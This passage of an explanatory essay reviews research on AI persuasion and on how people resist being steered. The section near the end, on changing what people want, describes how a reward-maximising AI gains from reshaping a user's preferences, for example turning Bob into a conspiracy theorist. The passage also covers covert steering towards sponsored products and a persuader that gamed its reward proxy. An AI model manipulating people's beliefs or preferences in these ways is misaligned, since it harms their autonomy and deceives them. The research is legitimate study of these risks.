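The two trials are compatible. If ratings on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 25, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to roughly a 3 per cent rise in the odds, which is within the corrected interval from the debates. With 150 debates for each kind of opponent, Salvi's team could not tell a tiny benefit from a large one.

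Personal data may also really have been more useful in the debates. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, whereas the most persuasive chatbots in the larger study could make more than 25 factual claims in a conversation. Suppose there are ten arguments for a policy, and each listener would find only one convincing. Personal data could help a chatbot choose which arguments to use if it had room for only two, but it wouldn't need to choose if it had room for all ten. Researchers could test this explanation by varying both message length and access to personal data in the same trial.

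The debates also required people to defend an assigned side. Their opinions tended to move towards that side, except when they debated GPT-4 and it had their personal data. A chatbot may need a different approach to persuade someone who is arguing against it.

In both studies, even a chatbot without personal data could read what the person wrote and respond to it. The trials therefore measured only what a profile adds to what a chatbot can learn from the conversation. The profiles were also fairly limited, and years of private messages or a record of which appeals had worked on someone before might help more. But giving digital twins more than 500 survey answers barely improved their accuracy, so simply making a profile longer may not help much.

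### Arguments that move most people

A persuader can try to work out what would convince a particular person, or use arguments that convince most people. Developers can find the second kind by measuring persuasion in many conversations and training a model on the results.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a listener's opinion would change. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the listener's opinion most. The magazine chose its renewal letters the same way. The method raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The companies' own, more advanced models gained only about 0.6 points. Predicting listeners' responses did help persuade them, but most of the benefit came without any profile of the listener.

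Training open-source models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no detectable gain in persuasiveness. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had more success with imitation in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They gave 835 Americans short texts on ten political issues. A small model's texts changed opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more after they trained it on persuasive arguments than before. However, they had previously trained that model on conspiracy websites, so part of the gain may have come from learning to write an ordinary argument.

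All the AI-written texts in that study used the reader's profile, yet GPT-4's changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. A profile was not enough by itself. Because the researchers didn't test any of the models without profiles, their results can't show how much the profiles contributed.

Newer models rely heavily on volume. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders. The 56 strongest humans had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition. They chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the AI systems still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than they did.

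The AI systems wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited the systems to human message length and reply speed, their factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The systems were then no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them.

When the AI ran at full speed, its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners examined, which suggests that the same approach works on many kinds of people. The human persuaders said that in most of their conversations they relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, but the persuaders chose their own methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

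Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. One possibility they suggest is that it raises the chance that listeners will come across the argument they are most receptive to. If so, a chatbot can make up for having little information about a listener by making more claims.

Overall, the data favour general arguments over a model of the individual, at least for changing opinions in a single conversation.

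These gains often came with less accuracy. In the 2025 study, 62 per cent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when researchers told it to argue with facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors don't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A chatbot that produces as many claims as it can may get more of them wrong.

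Listeners are unlikely to notice false claims. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied. A company that trains a chatbot only to persuade could therefore produce one that misleads people without intending to.

### Persuasion without a model of the listener

The small benefit from personal data could mean that AI systems are bad at using it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested this with a game in which the persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals.

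The target doesn't know four of the nine facts about the proposals. Learning two particular facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all of them would lead the target to choose a different one. The persuader therefore needs to know the target's values and existing knowledge to decide which facts to reveal. In some games the persuader could see this information, and in others it had to ask for it.

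The first target was a program that reasoned strictly from its assigned values. OpenAI's o3 model persuaded it 65 per cent of the time when o3 could see information about the target, but only 6 per cent when o3 had to ask for it. Human persuaders succeeded 22 per cent of the time when they could see the information and 29 per cent when they had to ask. So o3 was very good at using this information but bad at obtaining it.

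The researchers then had people play the target, with assigned values and a small payment for choosing well. Without seeing the target's information, o3 succeeded 51 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for human persuaders. With the program as the target, revealing facts at random would have succeeded only about 7.5 per cent of the time. Seeing the information had helped o3 greatly with the program, but it gave o3 no detectable advantage with people.

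This suggests that o3 persuaded people in ways that didn't depend on matching facts to their values. The evidence is thin because it comes from only 78 games with o3, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. Moore and colleagues also ran an experiment on people's real opinions. In both experiments with people, o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant when persuaders could see information about their targets, so the information may have had some value.

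### Practising on simulated people

Training a persuasive model can take far more conversations than developers could hold with real people, so many researchers use simulated people. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to persuade simulated people about matters such as healthcare and personal finance. After each exchange, they asked the simulated person three yes-or-no questions, including whether it felt more open to the proposal. They read the probability of "yes" directly from the model playing the person, which can't be done with a real listener, and rewarded the persuader when that probability rose.

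The trained persuader won full agreement in 52.5 per cent of 120 new scenarios, compared with 25.8 per cent for the best model without this training. It learned to begin by asking about the listener's concerns, then offer detailed plans and ask for a commitment. It also beat the untrained models when two unfamiliar language models played the listener, with success rates of 75 and 45 per cent.

When the researchers doubled the weight on the yes-or-no questions, the best result fell to 30 per cent. The simulated people still became just as open to the proposals but agreed to them less often, so the training had improved the measure without achieving the goal.

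Profiles seem to help much more in simulation. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on simulated clients and found that seeing the client's profile raised persuasion scores by 18 per cent on average. A likely reason is that the researchers used the profile to create the client, so the persuader could read the instructions that determined how the client behaved, whereas a real person's profile leaves out most of what affects their decisions. The researchers compared simulated clients with real ones, but only five people took part.

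Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) similarly found that estimating a simulated donor's personality during the conversation made their persuader more successful (*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*). In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), persuaders that had practised on varied simulated listeners did better with new simulated listeners.

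The choice of simulator can change which persuader looks best. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people how strongly they believed a claim after each message from a chatbot. The team then built a simulated listener with an explicit network of related beliefs. For example, believing that short videos harm attention might affect someone's belief that social media makes people stupid. Each argument shifts some of the probabilities in the network.

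The researchers tested five leading AI models and a program that only repeated that the claim was true or that it was false. When an ordinary language model played the listener, the repeating program ranked second of the six persuaders. When that language model also had a description of the belief network, the program ranked first. The program ranked last against the simulated listener that used the network to update its beliefs. A developer who trained a persuader on either of the first two simulated listeners might teach it to repeat itself.

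The network is probably the better simulator, since an AI judge rated its behaviour about as human-like as real people's. But it predicted particular people's final beliefs only slightly better than the other simulators did, so its ranking of the five AI models could still be wrong. Moore and colleagues leave open whether persuaders that do well in simulation would also persuade real people.

None of these studies shows that a gain measured in simulation carries over to real listeners. The adversary in the game with two squares kept most of its effect with real people, but that game is much narrower than a conversation.

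### From opinions to actions

Chatbots can persuade people to act, which doesn't necessarily follow from changing what they say they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, compared with conversations about something neutral.

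The chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. In the second study, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures, though it still added 16 points. The best strategy for signatures, which let the chatbot choose how to combine all the techniques, added 24 points. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause, so the chatbots were mostly getting supporters to act.

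*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports a similar gap between opinions and decisions. In an experiment with 407 people, the cues that changed how much an AI assistant persuaded them had no detectable effect on how much they relied on it.

In the contest with experts, participants could also donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

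Changes in opinion lasted somewhat better. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with experts, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. A persuader who wants a lasting change would probably have to keep talking to people.

The researchers paid people to take part in these trials. Without pay, few people may want to spend ten minutes discussing policy with a chatbot that is trying to change their mind, and Hackenburg and colleagues think getting people to engage may be the main obstacle to persuading them.

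### One person and a close vote

In the contest with experts, 48 of every 100 people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 after talking to a human. That is a large effect, but more than half still didn't support the policy. Some of the 48 might also have changed their answer without any persuasion.

The petitions give a clearer measure, because the researchers compared signing after persuasive conversations with signing after neutral ones. In the second study, about 20 more people in every 100 signed after the persuasive conversations, averaged across the eight strategies. If the chatbot discouraged nobody from signing, the other 80 did what they would have done anyway. A campaign could expect about 20 extra signatures per 100 people, but it couldn't tell which signers it had persuaded or make a particular person sign.

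People can also differ widely from the average. Moore and colleagues sorted 84 people into two groups by how their beliefs changed during a conversation. One group of 44 moved by about 4 points out of 100 on average, and the other 40 people moved by about 44 points. The overall average of 23 points is therefore a poor guide to how much any one listener changed. This doesn't prove that there are two natural types of people, because the sorting method would have divided any set of people into groups.

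A persuader can win a close vote without controlling any particular voter. Suppose 505,000 people plan to vote against a proposal and 495,000 plan to vote for it. Shortly before the vote, a chatbot tries to persuade 60,000 of the opponents, and 10% of them switch sides. If the other side does nothing similar, the proposal passes by 501,000 votes to 499,000, even though 54,000 of those 60,000 people still vote against it.

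## How can people who are closely modelled resist being steered?

People can counteract much of the effect of an attempt to steer them, even by a person or system that has a good model of them. They can notice when they are drifting away from what they want and go back, make themselves harder to predict, or get help from others. A patient, well-informed steerer could exploit weaknesses in most of these defences.

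### Correcting the drift

Suppose someone wants to spend half an hour a day on a video app, and let x be the number of minutes by which they exceed it. Each day the app's notifications add d minutes, and the person cuts back by a share c of the previous day's excess. The next day's excess is

x(k+1) = (1 − c)x(k) + d

The excess stops growing when the daily correction, cx, equals the daily push, d, so it settles at d/c. If the notifications add 1 minute a day, someone who corrects half the excess each day (c = 0.5) ends up 2 minutes over, while someone who corrects a tenth of it (c = 0.1) ends up 10 minutes over. The second person also recovers more slowly. A week after the notifications stop, they are still almost 5 minutes over.

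Neither person needs a model of the app. Like a thermostat, they need only a goal and a measure of how far they are from it. Steering therefore works best on people who have weak goals or get little feedback on results. In the game with two squares, players had no reason to prefer either square and never saw the reward the other would have given. Feedback is also poor when people choose a pension, since they may not find out for decades that they chose a bad one.

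An app with a good model can allow for the correction. To keep the first person 10 minutes over, it has to add 5 minutes a day instead of 1. But if it can't add more than 1 minute a day, it can't push that person more than 2 minutes over, however well it predicts them. It might do better by staying unnoticed. If the person ignores any excess below 5 minutes, the app can take up that time without resistance.

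### Choosing at random

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If you show heads 70 per cent of the time, an opponent who knows this can win 70 per cent of the rounds. If you choose with equal odds, independently each time, even an opponent with a perfect model of you wins only half. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium* describes the same idea in rock-paper-scissors.

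*Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* calls this kind of play the only strategy guaranteed to avoid exploitation. It would also have worked in the game with two squares, where someone who flipped a coin before each click would have chosen the target half the time, whatever the adversary did.

People are bad at this without help. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) had 52 students play 300 rounds for money against a simple program. The program counted what each student did after particular sequences of recent moves, and relied on whichever sequence length had worked best in the last few rounds. It beat more than 95 per cent of the students. In the results the paper lists in detail, the program won about 36 more rounds than it lost, which would have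 cost a student about 12 per cent of the winnings expected from random play.

Knowing about the predictor doesn't seem to help much. Wong, Merholz and Maoz (2021), in *Characterizing human random-sequence generation*, ran a similar contest over 200 rounds. They told some players that the computer would exploit patterns in their choices, so they had to be as random as possible. Only 4 of these 48 players beat the computer, compared with 3 of the 51 who weren't told this.

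Oddly, when measured by how far they could be compressed, the players' choices were on average about as random as computer-generated sequences. But this measure left out how players reacted to winning and losing, which the computer also used. Players also had only half a second to choose. After the game ended, their choices became less random again.

*Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* reports a more encouraging result. When people played against opponents that nobody could exploit, their pooled choices were roughly random. But pooled choices can look random even if each person has a different habit, which a program that adapts to each player can exploit.

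People are bad at choosing randomly, but they can solve this problem by tossing a coin. Language models also randomise badly. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured how much an opponent could gain by learning the habits of six models in a version of matching pennies. The gain was 16 to 56 per cent of the opponent's normal payoff, but at most 14 per cent when the models could use a random number generator.

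Randomising is a poor defence outside such contests, because people usually care what they get. A reader who likes one magazine and dislikes another gains nothing by flipping a coin between them. Always doing the opposite of what someone predicts, like Scriven's contrary chooser, is even worse if the predictor knows about it, because the predictor can then get the choice they want by announcing the opposite.

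### Knowing that someone is trying to persuade you

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such disclosure protects people from persuasion by having 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy.

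| What people saw | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

Labelling the chatbot as an AI made no detectable difference on its own, probably because at least 98 per cent of people in every group realised they were talking to one. Learning what the chatbot was trying to do halved its effect. People who learned this also reported arguing back more and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot.

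A general warning about AI persuasion may protect people about as well as one that names the chatbot's side. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were warned that developers or users can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present one side of an issue. The warnings cut the change in opinion by 48 per cent. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for added no detectable protection. The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally.

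In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a training exercise of about 15 minutes. Participants played a language model being trained, for example by guessing the next word and choosing the answer that would earn a higher reward. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money without giving a reason, or recommended hotels.

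The training lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent. If half of untrained people would give in, about 37 per cent of trained people would. The study had only 274 participants, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 49 per cent. The participants also knew that they wouldn't really have to pay. The charity's chatbot persuaded fewer trained people too, so the training may make people resist good requests as well as bad ones.

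Nobody knows how long any of this protection lasts. All three teams measured it in the same session as the warning or training, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that disclosures may become less effective as people get used to them. Their chatbot also had no information about who had seen its instructions. A system with that information could change its approach or push harder. A disclosure also helps only if the company tells the truth about its aims.

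Warnings may work less well when the persuasion is harder to see. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping experiment with 2,012 people in which chatbots steered customers towards sponsored products, mostly without their noticing. In a version with explicit labels, sales fell by 5 percentage points after the researchers explained the manipulation. Sales fell about as much in versions with no label, so the labels had apparently not told customers what they needed to know.

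### Acting together

People can also change what a company's model learns about them. One person's data rarely makes a difference, but a small, coordinated group can have a large effect. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large the group has to be.

Suppose a freelancing platform trains a model to recognise skills from CVs. A share α of the freelancers put a rare mark in their CVs, such as an unusual dash, and all list the same skill. Let ξ be the share of ordinary CVs that already contain the mark. If the model fits the data perfectly, the probability that it will assign the skill to a new CV with the mark is at least

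1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

If 1 per cent of freelancers take part and one ordinary CV in 10,000 has the mark, about 99 per cent of the CVs with the mark come from the group. The model learns what the mark means from those CVs, so it learns this almost entirely from the group.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested whether a coordinated group could steer a language model trained on 25,000 real CVs. When members added a mark to their CVs and changed their listed skills, fewer than 125 altered CVs were enough to control the model's predictions reliably. When members could only add the mark, the group needed about 10 per cent of the people who had the target skill to influence the predictions, and even then the model didn't reliably rank that skill first. Training the model for longer made it easier to influence. A company that learns more accurately from its users may therefore give a coordinated group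 more power over its predictions.

Fans of a musician could do something similar. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) trained a model that the streaming service Deezer had used on public playlists, some of which they had altered by inserting one song. Placing the song right after a rarely used one worked well, because the model had few other examples of what should follow it. By altering less than 0.01 per cent of the playlists, a group could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often.

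These groups steer the model towards something they want. To resist being steered, people might instead want the model to ignore something, such as a personal characteristic. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues show that a group can achieve this by supplying the labels that would be most likely if nobody knew the characteristic. This usually takes more people than steering the model does. If the characteristic changes the labels' probabilities by up to one percentage point on average, a tenth of the population can make a perfectly fitted model ignore it in at least 82 per cent of cases, but their theorem guarantees nothing for 1 per cent of the population.

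Organising a group is hard, partly because people can benefit without joining. Suppose outsiders get 80 per cent of the benefit, and joining takes effort equal to a tenth of the value of complete success. Joining is then worthwhile only if the group already succeeds more than half the time. Groups can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group that succeeded nearly every time on its own did so only about a quarter of the time when another group was active. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that a small group whose members mostly followed the plan could outperform a group twice its size whose members made more mistakes. These experiments used models that researchers had trained themselves, whereas a real company could delete a group's signal, such as an odd dash, if it spotted one in its data.

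### Rivals, friends and the option to leave

If two persuaders push someone in opposite directions, the person is moved only by the difference between the pushes. In the video app example, a rival that took away 1 minute a day would cancel the effect of the notifications. This could happen in an election, where each side wants to undo the other's work. But rivals often push in the same direction. Two video apps may compete for a person's evening while both make it harder to go to bed.

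People's option to leave limits how far a company can steer them, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner link good alternatives to lower performative power. But a company that can predict when each person will leave could still steer them almost to that point.

Friends and independent advisers help by telling people how far they have drifted, which raises c. This helps less if one AI assistant chooses a person's news, compares prices for them and reports how they spend their time. If the person tries to correct half the excess each day but the assistant shows only half of it, they will correct a quarter, and the excess will settle at 4 minutes instead of 2. If the assistant hides all of it, the excess will keep growing. People are therefore better off getting this information from someone who doesn't benefit from the drift.

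### Changing what people want

All the defences so far assume that people's goals stay the same. Suppose the person on the video app corrects half the excess each day but also gets used to watching more, so their goal moves 1 per cent of the way towards their actual viewing each day. If the notifications add 1 minute a day, the person is never more than 2 minutes over their current goal. But the goal rises by about 7 minutes in a year, and it stays there when the notifications stop. If they add 5 minutes a day, it rises by about 36 minutes. Correction can't undo this, because the person is now correcting towards the new goal.

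*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines when an AI system has an incentive to change people's preferences. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The system gets a reward of −100 the first time it shows him one. But seeing it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so the system gets +100 each time after that. A system that maximises reward over a single step will leave Bob alone, while one that maximises total reward over three or more steps will convert him. Bob will be satisfied with the result, though he would have hated it before he was converted.

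Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple setting in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after leaving it. If a system can earn a higher average reward in the long run by changing the person's preferences, changing them is the best plan for any system that looks far enough ahead. Making systems short-sighted doesn't fully solve the problem, because some harmful influence earns reward immediately. For example, clickbait attracts clicks right away but reduces trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

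The paper's examples are invented, so they show what behaviour a reward can encourage but not how often real systems behave that way. The paper also compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences a system should serve, and finds problems with all of them. A system that serves only people's original preferences could stop them from changing their minds for good reasons, while one that serves their final preferences has a strong incentive to manipulate them. It is safer to require that all of a person's possible selves prefer the result to having no system, but in Bob's case this would allow the system to do nothing.

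A person could write down what they want now and reread it in a year. If the half hour they wanted to spend on a video app had become an hour, they would notice, but they would still have to decide whether the app had changed their mind or they had come to enjoy the videos.
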